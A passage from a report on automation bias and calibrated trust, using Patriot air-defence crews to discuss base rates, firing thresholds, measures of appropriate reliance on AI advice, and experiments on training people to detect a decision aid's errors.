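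Even if the 25-minute figure is right, it is the time for a drill, and people who repeat a drill several times a day should get fast at it. That speed is valuable in Ukraine, where a battery that stays put may come under attack. But it is routine expertise, and very weak evidence of how the officer in the control station will handle a doubtful track.

### What the US Army says it has learned

Cavoli told the senators that American forces had learned from some of the Ukrainians' "employment techniques," but he did not describe them in open session. (NV presented the same remarks as new in March 2026, almost a year later.) Officials at Fort Sill said the Ukrainians had rearranged some crew positions because they saw no need for the American arrangement. They also said the Ukrainians fixed a coolant leak in about 20 minutes, a repair their trainer had expected to take three weeks.

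The more detailed lessons are mostly about survival. Chief Warrant Officer 5 Billy Gould, of the command that tested the first class in Poland, told Aviation Week that the Army was working with Raytheon on cables up to three times longer, so that one hit would be less likely to disable a whole battery. Air defenders were also using more decoys, with soldiers moving around them to make them look occupied. Gould said this had worked in Ukraine. Neither lesson addresses whether a crew can tell when the computer is wrong.

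The Army has tried to get such lessons into training faster. In April 2025 it activated a small unit in Europe for this purpose, which later grew into the Tactics, Innovation and Experimentation Battery, according to the U.S. Army's *TIE Battery takes the lead in Europe’s evolving air defense battle*. The wider system for sharing trainers' lessons had been less consistent. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the training of Ukrainian forces up to April 2024 and recommended that the Pentagon document how it assessed those forces and record trainers' observations in its lessons-learned database. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations.

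The official who spoke to Carberry concluded that soldiers with a solid foundation in missile defence can switch systems without much difficulty, so "maybe we can train a little quicker" as the Army modernises. That could well be true of an experienced Patriot operator learning the Army's new radar and command network. But a lieutenant who arrives at Fort Sill knowing nothing about air defence lacks that foundation, and the Ukrainian course is a poor guide to how long it takes to build.

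## What calibrated trust means and how reliance is scored

To find out whether Ukrainian crews relied on Patriot's computer too much or too little, a researcher would need to know how often the computer was right in the cases they faced, and what the crews did each time. Asking the crews how much they trusted Patriot would not reveal either.

### Misuse, disuse and abuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is a person's choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, and disuse is failing to rely on it when one should. As an example of misuse, Lee and See (2004) describe in *Trust in Automation* how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is that some paper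 mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms commonly cause disuse. They also listed factors that affect how well people monitor a machine, including workload, the machine's reliability and how clearly it displays its state. The last factor fits Hawley's account of the F/A-18 loss, in which the tactical director lost track of the firing mode.

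Designers and managers abuse automation when they automate a function without considering the effect on the people who work with it. The operator's job is then whatever tasks are left over. Hawley's team found much the same in Patriot's design. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

Organisations can also go from misuse to disuse. If Hawley is right that withdrawing Patriot's authority to fire took it out of the fight in 2003, commanders went from relying on it too much to hardly relying on it at all.

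### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that someone or something "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Reliance is whether a person accepts, checks or rejects a machine's output. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but have no alternative. The Patriot crew in the Tornado case had very little information beyond what their computer gave them, however much they trusted it.

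According to Hawley and colleagues, Major General Vane complained of Patriot operators' "lack of vigilance" and their absolute trust in automation. An evaluator can observe a lack of vigilance but has to infer trust. Operators who never question a track may trust the computer completely, or they may not know how to question the track, and these two problems need different training.

Lee and See define calibration as the overall match between trust and what a machine can do. Trust that exceeds the machine's abilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. Resolution is how much trust changes when reliability changes. If a classifier's reliability fell from 99% to 50% and a crew's trust barely changed, that trust would have poor resolution.

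Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular function or situation. A Patriot crew with high functional specificity might trust the computer to track a ballistic missile but not to distinguish an anti-radiation missile from a descending aircraft. With high temporal specificity, the crew would also trust missile tracks less after a nearby radar began interfering with its own.

Lee and See also identify three kinds of information on which people can base their trust:

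- Performance is what the machine does and how well it has done it so far.
- Process is how the machine works, and whether its methods suit the situation.
- Purpose is why the designers built it, and whether people are using it for that.

In 2003 a Patriot crew saw excellent performance. The system's broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles (process) and its engagement logic borrowed from nuclear defence (purpose) were reasons for doubt, but the crew would probably never have learned of them from its own experience. Lee and See add that trust with only one basis tends to be fragile, so a crew that knows only the machine's record may also lose too much trust after one bad failure.

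### Why a questionnaire can't show calibration

Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability, but a trust questionnaire measures only trust. If a crew rates its trust in a classifier at 6 out of 7, that may be about right if the classifier is nearly always correct that day, or far too high if it is wrong two times in three. Points on the scale don't correspond to percentages, so the rating can't be compared directly with the classifier's accuracy. An overall rating also combines functions and situations that a well-trained crew would treat differently.

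It would help to ask the crew for a number instead, such as how many of the machine's next 100 missile labels will be right. An evaluator could then compare the answer with the machine's record. But this would still measure what the crew believes, and crews don't always act on their beliefs.

Ratings are also a weak guide to behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Lee and See cite an older experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected more of its failures (53.4%) than low scorers did (18.7%). Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, but say this needs investigation.

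Military laboratories have developed their own trust questionnaires, which can help compare groups or follow one crew over time. To judge calibration, an evaluator also needs to know how reliable the machine was.

### One aid on two days

That reliability can change even when the machine doesn't. In an example with invented numbers, a decision aid detects 99% of missiles and wrongly flags 1% of other tracks as missiles. Out of 1,000 tracks, 5 are missiles on a quiet day and 500 are missiles during a raid.

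| | Quiet day | Raid |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles flagged | 4.95 | 495 |
| Other tracks flagged | 9.95 | 5 |
| All flags | 14.9 | 500 |
| Share of flags that are right | 33% | 99% |
| Missiles among unflagged tracks | About 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Share of all tracks labelled correctly | 99% | 99% |

On the quiet day, only about one flag in three is right, because a 1% error rate on 995 harmless tracks produces about twice as many flags as the five missiles do. The proportion of tracks that are really missiles is the base rate, and a crew has to know it at least roughly to judge how likely a flag is to be right.

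A crew should therefore trust the same aid differently on different days. During the raid, it should trust a flag more but be slightly more suspicious of an unflagged track. Telling the crew that the aid is "99% accurate" wouldn't help, because that is true on both days.

In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) demonstrated the same effect for collision alarms in cars. Even a sensitive alarm with a low false alarm rate will mostly go off when no collision is coming, because collisions are rare. Parasuraman and Riley thought designers often ignored the base rate when deciding how many false alarms to accept to avoid misses, and that this could lead operators to neglect the machine.

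Better engineering can help, but for nine in ten flags to be right on the quiet day, the aid's false flag rate would have to fall from 1% of harmless tracks to about 0.055%, or one in 1,800.

A second source of evidence is often a more practical remedy. If another sensor has the same error rates and errs independently of the first, a second flag raises the probability of a missile on the quiet day from 33% to about 98%. If the other sensor doesn't flag the track, the probability falls to about 0.5%. But if both sensors tend to make the same mistakes, as two Patriot batteries can, a second flag adds much less.

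### When to fire

A crew that knows the probability of a missile still has to decide whether it is high enough to fire. That depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes, a false shot and a missed missile. If *p* is the probability that the track is a missile, the expected cost of firing is (1 − *p*) × C(false shot), and the expected cost of holding fire is *p* × C(missed missile). Firing is the better choice when its expected cost is lower, which gives this rule:

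Fire only if *p* > C(false shot) / [C(false shot) + C(missed missile)]

| How bad a false shot is compared with a missed missile | Fire only if the probability of a missile exceeds |
|---|---|
| One-ninth as bad | 10% |
| Half as bad | 33% |
| Equally bad | 50% |
| Twice as bad | 67% |
| Nine times as bad | 90% |

On the quiet day, a flag alone justifies a shot only if a missed missile would be more than about twice as bad as a false shot. During the raid, a flag alone justifies a shot unless a false shot would be at least 99 times as bad as a missed missile. These harms also vary between tracks, since a missile heading for a crowded barracks matters far more than one that will land in empty desert.

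Under this rule, a perfectly calibrated crew should sometimes fire at a track that is probably not a missile, if the stakes are high enough. A well-calibrated crew knows how likely it is to kill a friendly pilot, but someone still has to decide what risk is acceptable. Crews can't make that decision well in a minute, so commanders have to settle most of it beforehand, in the rules of engagement.

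The rule also counts no loss for correct decisions, although every shot leaves a crew that is short of interceptors with fewer. And it applies only at the last moment when the crew can still act. Before then the crew can check, and on the quiet day one independent check would settle most cases.

### Scoring acceptance and rejection

The simplest way to score reliance is to count how often a person accepts wrong advice, which is over-reliance, and how often they reject right advice, which is under-reliance. An evaluator needs both rates because a crew that accepts all advice will show no under-reliance, and one that rejects all advice will show no over-reliance.

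Signal detection theory, which researchers also use to study radar operators, combines the two rates in a different way. It separates sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell right advice from wrong, from bias, which is how inclined they are to accept advice in general. The usual formulas are:

- Sensitivity: *d′* = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)
- Bias: *c* = −½ × [z(share of right advice accepted) + z(share of wrong advice accepted)]

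Here *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A negative *c* means the person leans towards accepting.

Suppose one crew accepts 90% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, while another accepts 60% of right advice and 22% of wrong advice. Both have a sensitivity of about 1.03, so they are equally good at telling right advice from wrong. The second crew looks far more careful only because of its bias, which is about 0.3, compared with about −0.8 for the first.

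Which crew does better depends on how often the aid is right in the test. If it is right in 90% of cases, the first crew decides correctly 85% of the time and the second 62%. If it is right in half the cases, the second crew does better, at 69% to the first crew's 65%. An evaluator who reported only accuracy could put either crew first by changing the mix of scenarios. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes a related problem, that two designs can produce equal accuracy while changing how much evidence people want before they decide.

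An instructor who tells the first crew to be more sceptical may only make it behave like the second. To improve a crew's sensitivity, the instructor has to give it a way to tell right labels from wrong ones, such as knowledge of what causes phantom tracks or access to another sensor.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its advice only 34% of the time if it was right and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong. By the formula above, these rates give a sensitivity of roughly 0.4, with a strong bias towards rejection. Berger and colleagues also concluded that people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and didn't use enough of it.

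That is nearly the opposite of what reviewers said about Patriot crews in 2003, which is a good reason not to assume that people always over-rely on machines. But these participants had usually formed a view of their own, and few of them had to decide within a minute whether something was about to kill them.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

Counting accepted advice also includes cases in which a person would have made the right decision anyway, and agreeing with the aid in those cases doesn't show that they judged its advice well. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to decide first, then show them the advice and let them change their minds. They count only cases in which the first decision and the advice differ and one of them is right.

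| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Follows the advice | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps own answer | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Follows the advice | Over-reliance |

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people follow the AI's advice when their first decision was wrong and the advice is right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often they don't follow the advice when their first decision was right and the advice is wrong. A perfect score is 100% on both.

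Schemmer and colleagues tried this with 200 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and the others also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it. RAIR was 29.6% without the highlighting and 38.9% with it, a difference that was only just statistically significant, while RSR hardly differed (71.9% and 69.5%). Average trust was almost identical, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7, so a researcher using only the trust questionnaire would have concluded that the highlighting had no effect.

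A combined score can mislead too. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations improved an overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, and the explanations didn't measurably help them tell right advice from wrong. An evaluator of weapon crews would want separate results for cases where the advice was right and cases where it was wrong.

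Researchers haven't settled on one method for scoring reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found three approaches, which differ on cases where a person starts with a wrong answer, gets wrong advice and stays wrong. Ten studies used an approach that counts such cases as over-reliance. Another ten followed Schemmer and colleagues and left them out. The other two looked at whether the AI's influence did good or harm, an approach that classes these cases as "detrimental reliance."

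All three approaches score a decision by its outcome. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) consider this a mistake in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. A crew that fires at a track with a 99% chance of being a missile has made a sensible decision even if the track turns out to be an aircraft, but scoring by outcome would record that decision as over-reliance.

Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and knows the probabilities. They then divide the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the aid too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. A supervisor who should follow the aid in 60 of 100 disagreements but follows it in 90 incurs a reliance loss. One who follows it in 60, but not the right 60, incurs only a discrimination loss. The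 method also weights mistakes by their consequences, so minor ones add little to the loss.

This is probably the best way to score reliance on a weapon, because it accounts for the fact that some errors are worse than others and doesn't count bad luck against the crew. But an evaluator can use it only with good estimates of how often the machine and the crew would each be right. For Patriot, those estimates would have to come from a large number of simulated engagements.

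Schemmer's measures would also be awkward to use in a Patriot cabin, where the computer labels the track before the crew has judged it. A simulator could hide the label until the crew committed to an answer, but this would change the job. A crew that has just made up its mind may resist the label more than one that sees it at once.

Wrong labels are also rare, which makes it hard to measure how often a crew rejects them. If a crew rejects 8 of 10 wrong labels in a test, its true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. An evaluator can get a more precise estimate by adding wrong labels, as Schemmer and colleagues did when they made the advice wrong half the time. But a crew that practises under those conditions may learn to distrust a machine that is usually right. The same trade-off applies to experiments on training.

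20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or crowd workers. The measures can be applied to soldiers, but typical scores from these studies are weak evidence of how a trained crew would perform.

### Objections

One objection is that nobody knows how reliable a machine will be in a new situation, and an enemy will try to create such situations. When Russia apparently changed how its missiles flew in 2025, Patriot's earlier record became a poorer guide to its performance. An enemy could also use decoys to cause false alarms until a crew stopped believing the alarms.

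A crew can still work out how much its ignorance matters. If decoys raised the false flag rate in the earlier example from 1% to 5%, the share of flags that were right would fall from 99% to 95% during the raid, but from 33% to 9% on the quiet day. The crew could keep acting on flags during the raid but would badly need a second source on the quiet day. Knowing how the machine works also helps in conditions where it has no track record. For example, a crew that knows the computer classifies by flight profile can guess which unfamiliar flight paths will confuse it. Both methods are only partial answers, because if an enemy finds a weakness that the designers don't know about, the crew's trust will be wrong until something reveals that weakness.

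Another objection is that the word "trust" doesn't suit machines. People trust a colleague partly because they think the colleague means well, and a radar classifier has no intentions. Lee and See accept that it is difficult to apply the idea to machines. They address the lack of intentions by defining a machine's purpose as what its designers intended. They also argue that the word is useful because people respond socially to technology, and their attitude to a machine affects whether they rely on it.

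The objectors have a good case when it comes to certifying a crew, because an evaluator can ask how likely the crew thinks a flag is to be right, and watch what the crew does, without mentioning trust. Guo and colleagues' approach needs no measure of trust. The concept of trust is more useful for explaining failures, such as when a crew knows that the computer makes mistakes but still never questions it.

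The hardest objection for Patriot is that a crew can be well calibrated on average and wrong in the one case that matters. Across the two days in the example, 97% of flags are right. A crew that gave every flag 97% confidence would be perfectly calibrated overall, but it would be almost certain of each flag on the quiet day, when two in three were wrong.

To correct that kind of error, the crew should judge a flag against similar cases, such as other flags on days with few missiles and many returning aircraft. In the Tornado case, the relevant comparison was with descending tracks near a friendly base. But a narrower comparison leaves fewer past cases to learn from, so the crew can be less certain of the percentage.

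A crew will make some errors even when its confidence is well calibrated. If it fires only when it is correctly 99% sure, about one shot in 100 will still be at something other than a missile. The crew can't avoid these errors without new information, so pilots also need protection that doesn't depend on the crew, such as reliable IFF equipment and safe return corridors.

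## Experiments on training people to rely on automation appropriately

An instructor can try to teach a crew to rely on a decision aid as much as its reliability warrants by telling them how reliable it is and why it fails, letting them experience its errors in training, or teaching them to recognise the situations in which it is weak. The instructor can also have them commit to a judgement before they see the aid's advice, or show them how their accuracy compares with the aid's. Experiments give most support to letting people experience the aid's errors, but that evidence comes mainly from engineering students at a simulator, whom researchers tested within hours of training.

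### Telling people how reliable an aid is

Reliability information is easy to provide, and people respond to it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide from pictures whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants had seven or ten seconds for each picture. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation, labelled as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some read that the algorithm or analyst had been through extensive testing and training, and others that it was still going through both. People changed their answers more often when they read that the testing and training were complete, but the difference was less than two percentage points.

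In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the aid was described as well tested (8.5% against 4.6%). A comparison group of 702 young, university-educated civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate under both descriptions (11.7% against 11.4%). The paper's summary table gives the cadets' overall rate as 14%, well above both of the cadets' figures above, so the ratio is probably more reliable than the percentages.

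Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It would be sensible if the description of the aid were true, but the experimenters had randomised whether the advice was right, so the "well-tested" aid was wrong just as often as the other one. The response therefore couldn't improve the cadets' decisions here, and it suggests that a false assurance from a manufacturer could mislead them.

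General warnings seem to have less effect. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), 24 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system that ran automatically most of the time. When something broke, a decision aid raised an alarm, named the fault and listed the repair steps. Students could check the aid by opening readings such as tank levels and gas flows, but each reading vanished after ten seconds, and they also had two small side tasks.

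All the students learned that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. Half then trained with an aid that worked perfectly, and the other half with one that gave no alarm for two of the ten training faults. In a 100-minute test afterward, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had trained with the perfect aid, 80% failed to notice the tenth fault before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training.

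When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the two groups did about equally well (22% and 18% failed to notice). The warned group had apparently learned from one real failure what the others had learned in training, but with a weapon, that first failure may kill someone.

The warning might have worked better if it had been more specific. It didn't tell students how often the aid would fail or why, so they had no reason to check one reading rather than another. A Patriot crew that knows stray radar signals can create false tracks has something definite to check. Every group in the experiment received a warning, so the results can't show that the warning was useless.

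### Meeting the aid's errors in training

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested exposure to errors with another 24 participants and a similar process control task. Participants who had experienced rare failures in training checked significantly more of the relevant information before acting on the aid's recommendation.

The improvement in checking didn't entirely stop people from following wrong advice. About a fifth of participants followed the aid's false recommendation, and these errors were associated with low levels of checking. Someone who has stopped checking can't tell a wrong diagnosis from a right one, even after training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey concluded that exposure reduces the risk but may not remove it. With so few participants, they could easily have missed a moderate effect of exposure on these errors.

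A larger experiment found such an effect. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), 88 engineering students used a later version of the spacecraft simulator. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. It then gave them either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before another wrong one. The other students had the same run of correct diagnoses but no early failure.

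Of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail, nine (20%) followed its wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with two (4.5%) of the 44 who had seen it fail. The difference is statistically significant, though it is only seven people. The number of correct diagnoses in a row made no significant difference, although the researchers had expected people to become more careless the longer the aid worked.

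Students' trust ratings also did not match their behaviour. The ratings fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but checking stayed high throughout. Students who had seen the failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others. An instructor who looked only at the trust ratings would have seen them recover and wrongly concluded that the lesson was wearing off.

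The students kept checking better for the whole two-hour session, but nobody tested them again a week or a month later. That is a serious gap for Patriot, where a crew might go from one training course to the next without seeing a wrong classification. It is also unclear how often a unit would have to repeat the exercise.

The experiment gives less reason to worry that practising with wrong labels will make crews distrust a machine that is usually right. A single failure was enough to keep the students checking for two hours, so training may require far fewer errors than measurement does.

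### Looking without seeing

The researchers stopped the simulator as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the last diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong advice, 6 had not opened all the readings they needed. The other 5 had opened every one, but 4 of them couldn't correctly recall what they had just seen, and 3 said that the nitrogen flow had been normal when it was much too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

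So an evaluator who only logs which checks a crew performs will pass some people who have stopped paying attention. By contrast, 73 of the 77 students who spotted the wrong diagnosis could recall the readings they had checked. An instructor could ask officers what a track's altitude or speed was, as well as whether they had looked it up. The experiment didn't test whether such questions would make people more attentive, but they would at least help the instructor identify those who weren't paying attention.

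Parasuraman and Manzey were more pessimistic in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that automation bias affects both beginners and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions." Manzey had also worked on the experiments in which exposure helped. Those results are compatible with the review's conclusion if "prevented" means eliminated, because two students in the 2012 experiment still followed wrong advice less than two and a half hours after seeing the aid fail.

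### Errors of a different kind

In the 2008 experiment with missed alarms, students who had met one kind of error did not become more careful about another. Those who had met faults with no alarm in training opened more readings when no alarm was showing (19 a minute, compared with 14 in the warned group). But when the aid raised an alarm and gave the wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 74% of all students followed it, split almost equally between the two groups.

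An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found the reverse. Students who trained with wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't watch the system more closely while the aid was silent. In both experiments, people became suspicious only of the function that had failed.

Lee and See call this functional specificity. It is partly good for calibrated trust, because one kind of failure needn't make people distrust the whole machine. But it also means that trainers have to demonstrate every important kind of failure. A Patriot crew that has practised with phantom missiles may question missile tracks diligently and still assume that nothing is in the sky when the screen shows nothing. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey recommended training with failures of each automated function. That is sound advice, but it can't cover undiscovered faults, as Rasmussen noted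 of training in general.

The 74% is also hard to reconcile with the 20% in the 2012 experiment, which used much the same simulator and similar students. The difference is probably related to how much the students checked. Those in the earlier experiment opened only about 60% of the readings they needed, while those in the later one opened more than 90% even without an early failure. Such a large gap between such similar experiments is a reason not to use either figure to predict how a missile crew would behave.

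### Teaching people where the aid is weak

A more ambitious approach is to teach people which situations make an aid unreliable. In 1998, Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman described what a model of trust in decision aids implied for training, and Masalonis and Parasuraman later examined situation-specific trust in air traffic control.

Knowing where the automation tends to err could help a crew a great deal when time is short. Suppose a computer mislabels 10 of 100 tracks, and 8 of those 10 are among the 20 aircraft descending towards a friendly base. A crew with time to query only 20 tracks will find about 2 of the errors if it picks tracks at random, but 8 if it knows to query the descending aircraft.

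The spacecraft experiments offer some indirect support, since students had no trouble treating the alarm and the diagnosis differently. However, an alarm and a diagnosis are visibly different, while a correct missile label looks identical to a wrong one. The crew has to tell them apart using other evidence, such as the track's route.

A direct test would give two groups of crews the same number of wrong labels in training, with instructors explaining to only one group what the wrong labels had in common. Both groups would then face a mixture of descending aircraft and ordinary tracks. If the explanation worked, the group that received it would query the descending aircraft more often than the other group, but would query the ordinary tracks no more often.

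### Judging before seeing the advice

If officers have to classify a track before they see the computer's label, they can't just adopt the label, and their judgement becomes a second piece of evidence. An officer who has already concluded from the route that a track is friendly can learn something if the computer disagrees. An officer who sees the label first may just look for reasons to agree with it.

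The aircraft-identification experiments and Schemmer and colleagues' test with hotel reviews can't show whether judging before seeing the advice helps, because every participant did so. Researchers like this procedure because it lets them see when advice changes someone's mind, so they build it into every condition.

A plausible drawback is that people stick to their own answers. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice from the AI in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, which they call algorithm aversion. But these figures probably overstate people's distrust. Each cadet had five of the easier rounds, and about four in nine rounds carried advice labelled as AI, which makes roughly 524 such rounds across all cadets. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly,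 saw the aid agree and kept the answer would then count as having rejected good advice.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer. To test whether judging first makes people stubborn, an experimenter would have to randomly assign some participants to see the advice immediately and give both groups the same total time. For a crew with a minute to decide, the time spent on a first judgement might matter more than any gain in independence.

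### Feedback on one's own accuracy

People also need some idea of how good their own judgement is. Someone who is right 55% of the time should usually defer to an aid that is right 90% of the time, but someone who is right 98% of the time usually shouldn't.

Horowitz and Kahn's participants had five practice rounds and learned immediately whether each answer was right. Those who got none right later changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, while those who got all five right did so 18% of the time. People seem to adjust their reliance to their own record, or those who are good at the task may simply rely less on help. The experiment can't separate these explanations because everyone got the feedback.

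Five rounds are also too few to show people how accurate they are. Someone who is right 80% of the time has about a one in four chance of scoring three or less out of five, and might then defer to an aid that is less accurate than they are. After 100 cases, the score would usually be within about eight percentage points of their true accuracy. A simulator could provide that many cases in a few sessions, though not if each case is a full air battle.

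Participants got no such practice with the aid, so they knew something about their own accuracy but had only a vague description of the aid's. An obvious next experiment is to show people their own accuracy record and the aid's side by side, separately for easy and difficult cases, and compare them with people who see only one record or neither.

Feedback also helps make exposure to errors effective. In the missed-alarm experiment, students recorded each fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them how well they had done after every 20-minute training unit. Without this feedback, some students might never have known that their aid was faulty. The experiment did not separate the benefit of experiencing the errors from the benefit of being told about them.

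### Experience with AI in general

Horowitz and Kahn mainly wanted to know whether people who know more about AI rely on it more sensibly. They combined quiz answers, familiarity with AI and experience of using it into one index. Their model predicts that people with the lowest scores would change their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The figure rises to 25% for people with somewhat more background and falls to 16% for those with the highest scores.

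They interpret the curve as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little overestimate how much they understand. In their account, complete beginners avoid AI, people with some knowledge rely on it too much, and people with a lot of knowledge rely on it about as much as they should. If so, a short AI familiarisation course could leave soldiers more prone to automation bias than no course would.

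The curve includes every changed answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so a person who changes more answers isn't necessarily showing bias. Horowitz and Kahn report that among people who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background used the advice more accurately, with the rate rising from about 50% to nearly 70%. The top of the curve is also based on few people. The average score was 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only about 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly.

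The civilians in the online survey worked without a crew or commander, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. Horowitz and Kahn defended using them by arguing that identifying aircraft in this way takes no special expertise and that fairly junior personnel would do it in practice. Their later work with the cadets weakens that defence, because the cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right while the civilians in the comparison group got 52%, hardly better than guessing between two options.

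When the AI was wrong, the cadets were also less likely to switch to its answer. Their predicted rate of switching was 8.3%, compared with 18.2% for the civilians, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. Kahn and colleagues describe this as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and suggest that West Point's teaching on AI and decision-making may explain the difference.

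Teaching may explain the difference between the cadets and the civilians, but nobody varied it. The civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, while the cadets took it in 2025, when AI was far more familiar. The cadets had also passed a selective admissions process. The index of AI background didn't significantly predict who followed wrong advice, which weakens the case that knowing about AI made the difference. Cadets are also future officers with little operational experience, so the result is weak evidence about how a sergeant would behave at the end of a long deployment.

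In both surveys, the researchers wrote the "AI" recommendations themselves in advance. Participants could usually check them against three visible features of the aircraft, just as the students could check the spacecraft's readings. Someone using a language model to summarise intelligence reports may have no such simple check. Kahn and colleagues note that current AI errors are often plausible falsehoods rather than obvious failures. Exposure could teach people that such errors happen but give them no practical way to find one.

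### When an aid is worse than none

Training can't make every automated aid useful. Wickens and Dixon found in 2007 that people can do worse with an aid than without one when its reliability is below roughly 70 to 75%. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, which draws on their work, puts the threshold at about 75% and explains that people may keep depending on a poor aid even when they would do better to ignore it.

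For example, suppose a person classifies 80 of 100 tracks correctly and an aid classifies 70 correctly, with errors unrelated to the person's. They will disagree on 38 tracks, with the person right on 24 and the aid right on 14. If the person defers to the aid on half of these without knowing which answers are right, the person's score falls from 80 to 75. The aid helps only if the person defers on enough of the 14 tracks where the aid is right and holds firm on most of the 24 where it is wrong.

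The threshold therefore depends on the person as much as the aid, and would also depend on how hard the errors are to spot. An aid that is right 70% of the time would help the typical civilian in Horowitz and Kahn's survey, who got only 53% of the practice rounds right. So although 75% is a reasonable point at which to start worrying, it is a poor pass mark for a modern system.

Many modern aids will score well above 75% in tests, but a high score doesn't guarantee that most of an aid's missile flags will be right. On a quiet day, most flags from the 99% accurate aid in the earlier example were wrong. An aid's accuracy can also drop below 75% in unfamiliar conditions without anyone noticing.

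### Whether training produces disuse

A crew that has learned to doubt the machine might start rejecting good advice or take too long to act on it. Neither simulator experiment reports how often students rejected right diagnoses. Their suspicion was limited to the function that had failed, though, which suggests they hadn't turned against the aid as a whole. The cadets followed wrong advice less often than the civilians did, without rejecting right advice more often, but this is weak evidence because of how Kahn and colleagues counted rejections.

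Even a little disuse could cancel the benefit. The table assumes that exposure to errors would cut a missile crew's acceptance of wrong flags from 20.4% to 4.5%, as it did for the students in the 2012 experiment. It uses the earlier example of 1,000 tracks and counts a false shot and a missed missile as equally bad.

| | Quiet day | Raid |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong missile flags | 9.95 | 5 |
| False shots that the training avoids | 1.6 | 0.8 |
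| Right missile flags | 4.95 | 495 |
| Extra rejections of right flags that would cancel the gain | 32% | 0.16% |

On the quiet day, the training would do more harm than good only if it made the crew much more reluctant to fire. During the raid, rejecting one more correct flag in about 620 would be enough. An experiment would need thousands of trials to detect a change that small, and none of these had nearly that many.

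Delay could have the same effect. The students had time to open every reading they needed, and those who had seen a failure opened nearly all of them. A crew that checked as thoroughly during a raid might let a missile through while still verifying the label. Trainers therefore need to test crews in both conditions under time pressure, and count the missiles they miss as well as the friendly aircraft they spare.

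## Displays that show an AI system's reasoning and confidence

A crew can check a machine's answer more quickly if the screen shows what the answer is based on. Transparency is how much a system shows its user about what it is doing, why, and how sure it is. Careful checking takes time that even a trained crew may not have, and transparency might help with this. But a transparent display gives the crew more to read, and a convincing reason for a wrong answer can make that answer harder to reject.

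### Three levels of transparency

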